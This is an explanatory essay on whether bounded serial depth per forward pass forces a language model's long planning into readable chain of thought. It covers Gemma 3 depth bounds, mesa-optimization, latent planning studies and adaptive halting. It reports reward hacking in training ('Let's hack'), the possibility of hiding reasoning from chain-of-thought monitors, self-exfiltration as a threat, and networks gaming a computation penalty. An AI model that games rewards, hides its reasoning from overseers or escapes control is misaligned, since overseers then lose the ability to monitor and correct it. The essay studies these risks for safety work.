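# Adaptive computation and latent recurrence: what happens to safety arguments that rest on fixed compute per token

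## The argument from fixed compute per token

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. It writes by running once for each token. In the standard design, the transformer, every run applies the same series of operations, whether the next token completes a stock phrase or answers a hard arithmetic problem. Some writers on AI safety find this reassuring. They argue that a single run has too few sequential steps for the model to carry out a long search or form a plan of its own, so it would have to do either in the text, where people can read it.

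Two kinds of design weaken the basis for that inference. In adaptive computation, a network does more work on some inputs than on others. In latent recurrence, a network's internal states feed back into it, so it can keep computing without producing any tokens. How much either one weakens the argument depends on what the argument assumes, and understanding those assumptions requires some knowledge of how a transformer works.

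### How a transformer produces text

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. It computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for every token so far, compares the query with the keys, and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The vectors between layers are the model's hidden states, which no one designed for people to read. The model uses the last position's final vector to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. One run through all the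 layers is called a forward pass.

The software then samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass on the longer text. A predictor is a model trained only to give good probabilities for the next token. When a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, researchers call that text its chain of thought.

Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values do not change when a new token arrives. The software stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each pass. Apart from the text, this cache is the only thing a standard transformer keeps from one pass to the next.

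### Serial and parallel work

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four people working in parallel can finish in three rounds. In the first round, each person adds two of the numbers. Two people then add the four results in pairs, and one person adds the last two. The total work is still seven additions. The three rounds are the serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps where each step needs the result of the one before. Adding more people cannot reduce the number of rounds below the serial depth.

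Transformers do a lot of computation in parallel and relatively little in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this with a measure from complexity theory. It treats the network as a circuit of simple operations and measures how long the longest path from input to output must be. That length is also the time the computation would take with one processor for each operation. Opaque serial depth counts only the stretches of the path that pass through no readable intermediate step.

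### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal process, not its outward behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

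Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches for network weights that lower a loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the resulting network also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer, and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. They caution that the term refers to the network itself, not to a smaller agent inside it. The worry is that, because nobody specifies the mesa-objective, it may match the training loss on the training data but diverge from it elsewhere, and the system would then competently pursue the wrong goal.

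Why would training produce an inner search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose a task comes in N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can apply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of candidates. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of search for itself when it runs. Whatever remains goes into ready-made habits, spread over the N situations. Each situation then receives

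(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and training favours the x that makes this sum largest. One more bit of run-time search pays for itself whenever N is greater than the extra cost of building it in. Varied tasks therefore pull towards inner search, and narrow ones towards habit.

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model is crude. In a footnote, they add a maximum for x that the formula omits, since a learned algorithm has only limited computation available when it runs. The argument from fixed compute per token is about that maximum. They also expected recurrence and memory to favour inner optimizers, because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a search. They expected a penalty on running time to disfavour inner optimizers, because training would then do more of the work in advance. All of this was theory in 2019, when they had no example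 of an unplanned inner optimizer to test it on. They also noted that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition.

### The four premises

The argument can now be put in four numbered premises, of which the fourth doubles as the conclusion.

1. One forward pass holds a bounded number of serial steps.
2. Beyond that bound, nothing passes from one step of generation to the next except text.
3. Open-ended optimization, a search that can go on for as many steps as the problem needs, takes more serial steps than the bound allows.
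4. So any such optimization must run across tokens, where people can read it.

The first premise, that a single pass can do only a limited amount of serial computation, is the firmest. The network has a finite number of layers, and each performs a finite number of sequential steps. A single pass therefore cannot run an algorithm that needs more serial steps than the layers provide, and different training data, fine-tuning or a better training method will not change that.

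Identifying those algorithms is much harder, for several reasons that defenders of the argument concede. Any part of an algorithm that can run in parallel needs fewer sequential steps, as the eight additions did, so the number of steps in the obvious procedure is a poor guide to how many must run in sequence. Multiplying by repeated addition takes more steps as the numbers grow, but far faster methods exist, and training might find a method that no human has written down. A very wide network can also replace steps with stored answers, and in the limit of infinite width, a shallow network can approximate practically any function.

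Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the same point in terms of circuits. Any function of n inputs has a circuit of depth about n if the circuit may be exponentially large, because it can be a giant lookup table. They exclude such tables by requiring that the circuit's size grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, and they acknowledge that this may not exclude every odd case. This looks like a reasonable way to handle the objection. A table that listed the best move for every chess position would involve no search when consulted, but no one could build it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, add that complexity theorists doubt there is any good general way to replace depth with a modest amount of extra width. That belief is about problems in general, so the replacement might still work for particular problems.

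One could also estimate the network size a task requires by training networks of increasing size and noting the size at which they first succeed. This gives only an upper bound, since a better training run might have succeeded with a smaller network. For a dangerous capability, the experiment is also a poor idea because success would create a network that has the capability.

The third premise, that open-ended optimization exceeds the bound, has some support from theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve this planning problem in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning within one pass. The result describes how difficulty grows with problem size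 and gives no figure for any particular model or plan.

The four premises therefore exclude only open-ended searches, those too large to finish in one pass. A network that weighs a dozen candidate moves in a few layers and picks the best by its own standard is still possible, and it fully meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The premises also don't exclude goal-directed behaviour that involves no search. If training has instilled habits that reliably push towards some outcome, the network can act on them in very few steps. On Hubinger and colleagues' account, a limit on run-time computation should even encourage such habits, since it moves the optimizing into training.

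The first three premises don't establish the last clause of the fourth, "where people can read it". They imply only that a long search must pass through tokens. Whether the tokens mean what they appear to mean depends on how models learn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human writing should use words roughly as humans do, because this helps it predict human writing. Later training that rewards only correct answers weakens this reason, though they judge that such training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than imitation has. They also note that a transformer can in principle hide computation in innocent-looking text in a way no observer could detect. In tests where a model needed its chain of thought to do well at a task, models have so far struggled to evade a monitor reading it. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as a break in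 the opaque path even when training has made it illegible in practice. This convention is sensible for comparing architectures, but it means a model can satisfy the first two premises even if people can understand little of what it writes.

### The argument as a case for safety

People who cite the bound as a reason for confidence usually pair it with goal agnosticism, the proposal that a pure predictor has no preferences of its own about the world outside its predictions. The main argument for goal agnosticism rests on the training loss rather than on depth, but the two ideas support each other. A predictor can imitate a deceptive character, and if a single pass were powerful enough, all of that character's scheming could happen inside it, with only the finished deception appearing as output. If each pass is small, the scheming has to unfold over many tokens, and a model with no stake in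 the outcome has no reason to disguise the intermediate ones. It also has to write out its working on a hard problem, because it uses those tokens to solve the problem.

The argument is better read as advice to designers to keep each step small and keep the state between steps in human language. It claims too much as a description of existing models, and its defenders have not really offered it as one. People routinely ask a large model to do a great deal in one pass, and the more it does there, the harder it is to interpret. Following the advice has drawbacks, because a network too small to do much in one pass is a poor language model when used in the ordinary way, and a method that made small steps competitive would also make AI more capable.

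### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Meta and New York University, drew a different conclusion from the same bound. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he listed a "constant number of computational steps between input and output" among the defects of language models and concluded that they do not really reason or plan. He explained his reasoning the same month in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that because the computation per token is constant, the computation spent on an answer is the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. People think for longer about harder questions, so he concluded that language models lack System 2, the psychological term for slow, deliberate thought.

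(His slides also contain a better-known argument, that if each token has a chance e of going wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. That concerns the build-up of errors and has no bearing on depth.)

The multiplication is sound as a first approximation, but the conclusion does not follow, because the number of tokens is not fixed. A model that answers an easy question in three words and writes three thousand words of working for a hard one uses more computation on the hard one. LeCun came close to granting this when he was asked whether language models can do something like reasoning. He replied that they can in a very simple way, by generating many candidate texts and selecting the best, which he called a horribly inefficient kind of optimization over token sequences. That fits the fourth premise rather well, since the optimization happens across tokens.

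LeCun's proposed remedy matters more for safety than his complaint. He proposed systems that form an abstract representation of an answer, improve it step by step against an objective, and turn it into words only at the end. LeCun regards such systems as controllable because engineers would write the objectives and add "guardrail" terms to them. But the systems would also run an open-ended search without producing any intermediate text. The safety argument relies on models lacking this capability, which LeCun considers a deficiency.

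### Why the cache does not break the second premise

The essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* states the second premise most plainly. It describes a language model as a function from recent tokens to probabilities for the next one. It says the model has no persistent hidden state of mind, and that any concepts or schemes that arise inside the function vanish at each step. Taken literally, this overlooks the cache, which stores a set of hidden vectors for every earlier token and makes them available to each new pass.

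The cache does not let a model extend a private train of thought from token to token, because reading from it adds no sequential steps. In a model with forty layers, the tenth layer at token 100 stores a key and a value that depend on the nine layers below. At token 500, only the tenth layer can use them, and there are thirty layers above it, as many as if nothing had come from the cache. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a hidden path can go up to a higher layer or right to a later token, but never back down. Information can get from the top of the stack to the bottom only by becoming a sampled token.

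In a transformer, each step that a hidden path takes to a later token uses up a layer. In some recurrent networks, an older family, the state at one token feeds the state at the next within the same layer, so a hidden path can step to the right at every token and grow as long as the text, though it still cannot go down to a lower layer. A design that returned top-layer states to the bottom of the next pass would also let hidden paths go down without passing through text.

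The text also determines everything in the cache. If the software deleted the cache and reran the model on the same tokens, the model would compute the same keys and values, apart from rounding.

A transformer does have memory across tokens, though. A conclusion it reaches at token 100 can remain available at token 500 without appearing in words, so "only text passes between steps" is false without qualification. The second premise is true only with the qualification "beyond that bound", because a transformer can keep an unwritten thought indefinitely but cannot extend it past the top layer without writing something.

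### What is fixed and what grows

"Fixed compute per token" is imprecise even for an ordinary transformer. Standard attention compares the query for each new token with the key of every earlier one, so it takes about a thousand times as much computation at position 100,000 as at position 100. LeCun's constant fairly describes the feed-forward parts, but not attention.

Serial depth barely grows as the context gets longer, because the extra work runs in parallel. The model can make all the comparisons at once and then add up the results in pairs, which takes 7 rounds for 100 terms and 17 for 100,000. These rounds add to a larger number that depends on the width of the model's vectors and doesn't change with the length of the text. For a model whose vectors have 4,000 entries, Sheffield and colleagues calculate that going from a context of one token to a billion would less than double the depth.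 Current models tend to have sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens, so their depth grows even less. The argument would be more accurately called the argument from bounded serial depth per token.

Total computation over a whole answer was never bounded in this way. Each sampled token passes through all the layers again, so a thousand tokens of reasoning can hold a chain of computation a thousand passes long. The model in effect sets the length itself, since it stops when it produces an end token. The only other limits are the context length and the budget. Sheffield and colleagues observe that developers have added serial computation by having models write more reasoning, while the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly. By their measure, a complete run of written reasoning has the same opaque depth as a single pass at full context length, even if the model summarises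 its own context in text, keeps written notes or exchanges written messages with other models.

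## How much one pass of a fixed-depth model can compute: Gemma 3

Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, has a published architecture, so anyone can count the steps in one pass. The layer is an obvious but loose unit for this count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether a normalization step should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a simple linear one. Measuring the network as a circuit avoids such questions.

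### Circuit depth

In complexity theory, a circuit is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers enter on input wires and pass through gates, each of which does one simple operation, and no wire leads back to an earlier point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function made up of mathematically well-behaved pieces to a single number. All numbers have the same fixed precision. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

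Many circuits can compute the same function, so they define a network's depth by the shallowest:

depth(network) = min over circuits C of the length of the longest path in C

Here C ranges over the circuits that compute the network's function and are not exponentially large.

The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has only one input, so it needs one multiplication and one ReLU, or 2 steps. Each neuron in the second does four multiplications at once (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps), and applies the ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4. The output neuron does the same without the ReLU, so it takes 3 steps. The depth of the network is 2 + 4 + 3 =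 9.

Width adds little to the depth. If each hidden layer had four thousand neurons instead of four, the number of weights would rise from 24 to about 16 million. Each of the two sums would take 12 rounds instead of 2, so the depth would rise only from 9 to 29.

### The bounds for Gemma 3

Opaque serial depth applies the same count to a whole run of text generation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the run as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every token, where each copy's output feeds into the later copies. They mark some nodes of this circuit as interpretable, always including the overall input and output, and measure the deepest computation between marked nodes. For Gemma 3 they mark every token, so the deepest computation is the single pass that produces the last token of the longest permitted text.

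| Model | Layers | Depth with T tokens of text | Depth at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers. In 52 of them, attention covers only a fixed window of recent tokens, and in the other ten it covers the whole text. Each of those ten layers adds up T terms twice, once to make the attention weights sum to one and once to combine the values. Each sum takes log₂ T steps, which gives the 20 log₂ T term. At the full length of about 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17, so the length of the text accounts for 340 of the 11,662 steps.

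A windowed layer of the 27B model has a depth of 185 steps. Attention takes 75 of them, the feed-forward network 32, two additions 2, and four normalizations the other 76. The normalizations only rescale the vector to a standard size, yet they make up roughly two-fifths of the layer's depth, so it would be a mistake to read 11,662 as a number of thoughts.

The figures are upper bounds because nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the one formed by the network's own operations. This may overestimate the minimum depth, but that doesn't weaken the first premise, that one pass holds a bounded number of serial steps. A computation that needs a chain of more than 11,662 of these operations still cannot fit in one pass of Gemma 3 27B.

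Upper bounds are less reliable for comparing models, because a difference may only reflect how much effort went into simplifying each circuit. The DeepMind group also wrote a program that computes the bound automatically, and it gives 14,856 for the same 27B model. The program follows the code literally, so it may count adding a constant as a separate step where a person would fold it into the preceding sum. It gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The group takes this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than ordinary models with similar computation per token. But their example had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and 128,000 tokens, so the mixture-of-experts design may explain only part of the gap.

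### Which nodes count as readable

The bound on opaque serial depth depends far more on which nodes count as interpretable than on any detail of the arithmetic. Suppose Gemma 3 27B writes a thousand tokens of reasoning. If every token counts as readable, the opaque serial depth is still at most 11,662. If none does, the hidden path runs through all thousand passes and the bound rises to nearly 11.7 million.

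Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that no precise definition of interpretability exists to settle the matter. Besides asking what training optimized a node for, they propose a practical test: an observer should be able to answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's contents alone. They also describe a check that Fabien Roger devised, which replaces the reasoning with a paraphrase that keeps its human meaning. If the model then does worse, it may have been using something in the words that people do not see there. (Paraphrases can also upset a model for innocent reasons, so Roger first trained the model lightly on the kind of text in question.)

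These tests need a trained model, but Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wanted a rule that a developer could apply while still choosing an architecture. They count a node as readable if it meets three conditions. First, pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which may include code or images. Second, later changes did not add possible outputs that pre-training had given no meaning. Third, nobody modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden states.

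The two groups disagree about at least one real design. Some researchers have models pass on a weighted mixture of several candidate tokens, instead of a single sampled token, at each step of reasoning. The DeepMind group would call these states interpretable, since they consist of tokens and the training has not changed. They are opaque under the Redwood rule, because such mixtures don't occur in pre-training. So a thousand steps of this reasoning would have the depth of one pass by the DeepMind standard and of a thousand passes by the Redwood standard.

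### A worked example on the Redwood scale

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the width of the vectors, and S the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean each logarithm is rounded up. The formula comes from six long sums that each layer has to do in order. Attention sums across the width to form its queries, keys and values. It then sums across about 128 entries to compare a query with a key, across the S positions to combine the values, and across the width again to produce its output. The feed-forward network sums across the width and then across its inner layer, which is usually four times as wide. A few single steps make up the rest of the 17.

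For a model with 120 layers and a width of 8,192 (2¹³), processing a text of 2²⁰ tokens (about a million), each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89, so the whole pass has a depth of 120 × 89 = 10,680. Doubling the length of the text would add 120, doubling the width would add 480, and doubling the number of layers would add 10,680. A model that runs its layers several times per token, or feeds hidden states from one step into the next, multiplies the total depth by the number of loops or steps.

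This 10,680 isn't directly comparable with DeepMind's 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, because DeepMind's method gives depths about twice as large as Redwood's. For Gemma 3 1B, where both groups did the calculation in detail, DeepMind's bound is 4,490 and Redwood's is 1,954. Redwood allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the products and apply the ReLU. Gemma's activations have only 16 bits, so two fit into each 32-bit number and the first round of a sum can add four at once. Most of the rescaling adds no depth, because a circuit can compute the scaling factors while it does the next sum. Redwood's formula gives about 5,300 for Gemma 3 27B, half the depth of the 120-layer example. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's,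 computed in the same way.

On their scale, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If this trend continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three to four years.

The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs two normalizing routines of about 100 repetitive steps each, or about 12,200 steps in total. Each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly conceal any reasoning. The Redwood group calls this a flaw in its definition.

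### Circuit classes and planning

The third premise, that open-ended optimization takes more serial steps than one pass allows, needs different support, because counting gates doesn't show which problems they can solve. Complexity theorists address that question by grouping problems into classes. One class, TC⁰, contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth, or number of serial steps, stays fixed as the input gets longer, while the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The gates include AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on.

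*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that transformers fall within the uniform version of TC⁰ if the number of bits in their internal values grows only logarithmically with input length. In the uniform version, one small program can generate the circuit for every input length. Earlier results lacked this condition, and without it TC⁰ contains problems that no computer can solve, which makes membership hard to interpret.

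Such transformers therefore cannot solve certain problems exactly once the input is large enough. These include solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, and a standard form of AI planning. Most of these results depend on conjectures that theorists widely believe but have not proved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of planning in Markov decision processes. An ordinary computer can do this in polynomial time, so the total amount of work is manageable, but theorists believe that too much of it has to be done one step after another.

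Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train, and conjecture that any equally parallel architecture will share it. If so, an architecture without the limit will probably be less efficient to train.

These theorems show less about Gemma 3 than one might hope. They hold for "large enough" inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is small. In many cases they rule out only exact solutions, but a harmful plan need not be optimal. TC⁰ also requires only that depth not grow with the input. Networks with 62 layers and 6,200 layers both qualify, as does a looped model with a fixed cap on its loops, so we can't tell from a model's membership in TC⁰ whether it plans badly or fairly well in one pass.

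The conjectures would also be hard to prove. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) points out that the best proven lower bounds for TC⁰ circuits require only slightly more than n wires for an input of length n. These bounds are too weak to imply any limit on encoder-only transformers, in which every token can attend to every other, and proving stronger ones is a major open problem. The assumption about precision also matters, because theorists have shown that a transformer with unlimited precision can compute anything a computer can. But *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that transformers stay within TC⁰ even at precision far beyond practical use, so the assumption is mostly of theoretical interest.

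In theory, written reasoning changes what a fixed-depth model can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) treats the number of reasoning tokens as a resource, alongside precision and width, and defines a class of solvable problems for each number of tokens. The class for zero tokens contains the problems a model can solve in a single pass.

### Why hard tasks should force visible reasoning

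*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses the limits of a single pass to make a practical case for reading what models write. It describes the chain of thought as a transformer's working memory, which the model needs for hard enough tasks and which people can by default understand. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

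They distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to think out loud when it doesn't have to. Many of monitoring's successes may rest on propensity. Models that cheat in training environments have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, but nobody has established that they needed to. Propensity could disappear if training penalized long reasoning or if a model learned that someone was reading, while necessity would remain because it depends on the architecture.

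Korbak and colleagues note that even when a task forces a model to reason visibly, the visible part might be harmless and the incriminating part might happen inside the passes. They think many of the worst outcomes, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably do require long planning, but they leave the question open and note that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. They also expect fewer tasks to require visible reasoning as models become able to do more inside a pass. They give no figure for how hard a task must be before it requires visible reasoning, and the figure cannot be derived from the bounds on Gemma 3, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

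### Planning without writing anything down

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task designed to measure how much one pass can compute for one kind of planning. The model reads a list of links that form a star, with several branches of equal length running out from a centre. Given the node at the end of one branch, it must name the first node on that branch. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the right branch from the others, so the model has to trace the path link by link, and changing the branch length changes the number of steps. Each model was trained on a single branch length, and training rewarded only the final answer.

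A small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned branches of three steps but failed at four, and adding layers or attention heads did not help. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the group could not fine-tune, reached seven with worked examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. These scores are generous because a model passed at a given length if it reliably beat guessing for even one number of branches. Models taught to write out the path solved twenty steps, the longest length tried, after only twenty training updates.

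One pass of Gemma 3 27B has a depth in the thousands on either scale. Qwen3-32B has more parameters, yet it managed only five links, so the ceiling evidently does not come from the depth of the circuit. Other findings that Xu and colleagues discuss support this. The best model trained on five-step branches could handle branches of up to eight steps, even though training directly on six, seven or eight steps failed. In earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on easy and hard problems together learned to plan at least fifteen steps ahead in one pass. So the models could carry out the procedure but had trouble learning it when only a fully correct answer gave any training signal.

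Xu and colleagues treat the ceiling as a safety margin for monitoring, which is fair for models trained in the usual way on tasks of this kind. It is weaker support for the third premise, because a developer who happened to use a better curriculum could raise the ceiling without changing the architecture, and someone who checked only the architecture would not notice.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies a more everyday kind of planning, in which a model prepares for a word it has not yet written. To finish the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters planned this way consistently. In rhyming verse, the models kept track of when a line was about to end and what it should rhyme with, but even the large ones did not choose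 the earlier words to suit the coming rhyme. Size helps with plans one or two words long. In the star task, it increased the number of branches a model could handle much more than their length.

A broader measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) estimates time horizons for frontier models working without a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues welcome such tests but doubt that any single estimate is reliable. The estimate may be too low if a model told to answer immediately performs below its ability, or too high if heavy fine-tuning meant to draw out its best performance teaches it new abilities.

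### Look-ahead in a chess network

The clearest evidence that a single pass can look ahead comes from chess. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, a quarter as many as Gemma 3 27B, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. With one pass per position, it plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

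The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not, hoping that rules of thumb would not be enough to solve them. They then used activation patching, which meant running the network on a puzzle, replacing the hidden state for one square in one layer with the state from a slightly altered board, and measuring how much the network's confidence in the correct move fell. The square where the player's second move would land had an outsized effect in the middle layers. (The researchers call this the third move because they count the opponent's reply.) Patching that square in layer 10 was enough to cut a 50% probability for the correct first move to about 13%. Patching even the most influential unrelated square had a much smaller effect.

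They also found an attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention layer, that seems to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, would cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple classifier could predict the best third move from the network's hidden states with 92% accuracy.

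In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended this result, finding that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines of play. How it does so varies a great deal with the position. This comes close to an inner optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, but the chess results do not show the explicit objective that their definition requires. Leela also does not predict human text, and training on text may reward look-ahead much less than chess does. The results do establish that a few layers are enough for a short search and that ordinary training can produce one.

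Such a search does not necessarily determine the network's output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that Leela "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead fails on them or works but is overridden. It concludes that learned priors about which moves are generally good can override the look-ahead's result.

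## Learned halting: Adaptive Computation Time, the Universal Transformer and PonderNet

Gemma 3 and the Leela chess network run the same number of layers on an easy input as on a hard one. A network can vary this number by applying one set of layers repeatedly and using a halting rule to decide when to stop and give an output. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) traces *recurrent* designs of this kind back at least to a "halting neuron" that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2012. His network stopped when the neuron's activation passed a threshold.

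Such a rule is hard to train. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so the loss has to change smoothly as the weight changes. The number of steps jumps from three to four, which leaves gradient descent with no signal about which way to adjust the weights. Schmidhuber's design passed no gradient to the stopping time, and the three methods below differ mostly in how they get around this problem.

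### Adaptive Computation Time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, carries a state vector from each item to the next, and normally updates that state once per item. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), which lets the network update its state several times per item, using the same weights each time. An extra input indicates whether an update is the first for the current item or a later one.

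After each update n, a halting unit turns the state sₙ into a number between 0 and 1:

hₙ = σ(W·sₙ + b)

W and b are learned, and σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into that range. The network adds up these halting values and stops at the first step where the total comes close enough to one:

N = the smallest n for which h₁ + … + hₙ ≥ 1 − ε

Graves set ε to 0.01. Without it the network could never stop after a single step, since σ never quite reaches one. Each step then receives a weight, which Graves calls its halting probability. For every step before the last, the weight is simply hₙ. The last step gets the remainder, R, which is whatever is needed to make the weights sum to one:

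R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h₍N−1₎)

The network's output is the weighted average of its outputs at all N steps. It averages its states in the same way and carries the result to the next item.

Suppose a network predicting the next character computes these invented values for one token of input. The last column is the network's score for the letter "e".

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight | Score for "e" |
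|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 5 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 4, so N is 4. The first three values add up to 0.8, which leaves a remainder of 0.2. The final score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.3.

If extra steps cost nothing, Graves expected a network to compute for as long as it could, because more computation helps it avoid errors. He therefore added a ponder cost to the training loss:

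total loss = prediction loss + τ × (sum of N + R over all items)

The token above has a ponder cost of 4.2, which adds 0.0042 to the loss when the time penalty τ is 0.001. The cost includes the remainder R because R changes smoothly, unlike the step count N. Training treats N as a constant and lowers R by raising the earlier halting values. Once the first three add up to 0.99, the model halts without taking the fourth step.

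The cost still jumps at that moment. With halting values of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.43, the total after three steps is 0.98, so the network takes a fourth step and the ponder cost is 4.02. If the third value rises to 0.44, the network stops at step 3 with a remainder of 0.45, and the cost drops to 3.45. Graves described the cost as smooth in an earlier version of the paper, until colleagues pointed out the jumps. In practice, he ignored these jumps. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots the same discontinuity and reformulates the method in terms of probabilities.

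It would have been more natural to penalize the expected number of steps, treating each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step, but Graves reports that networks trained this way learned to "cheat". They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero for many steps, and then halted. Nearly all the probability was on step 1, so the expected number of steps stayed close to one. The networks gave the late steps much larger output vectors, so those steps still affected the result. If the first step has a weight of 0.98 and the last 0.02, the last step contributes more to the weighted average once its output is more than 49 times as large. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on computation to be one of the pressures discouraging inner search, but here ordinary training produced networks that avoided such a penalty, without any intent to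 do so.

Graves tested ACT on tasks that pack a sequential problem into a single input. In the parity task, the network received up to 64 values of 1 or −1 at once and had to determine whether the number of ones was odd. Without ACT, its error rate was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the mean error was below 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of values. When adding numbers of up to five digits, the most efficient networks took about one extra step per extra digit. Sorting improved less, with the error falling from about 12% to 6%, and the best networks used about nine times as much computation.

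However, the number of steps did not reliably measure difficulty. In a task that chained logical operations such as AND and OR, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single operation. The results also depended heavily on τ, which Graves had to choose by trial and error.

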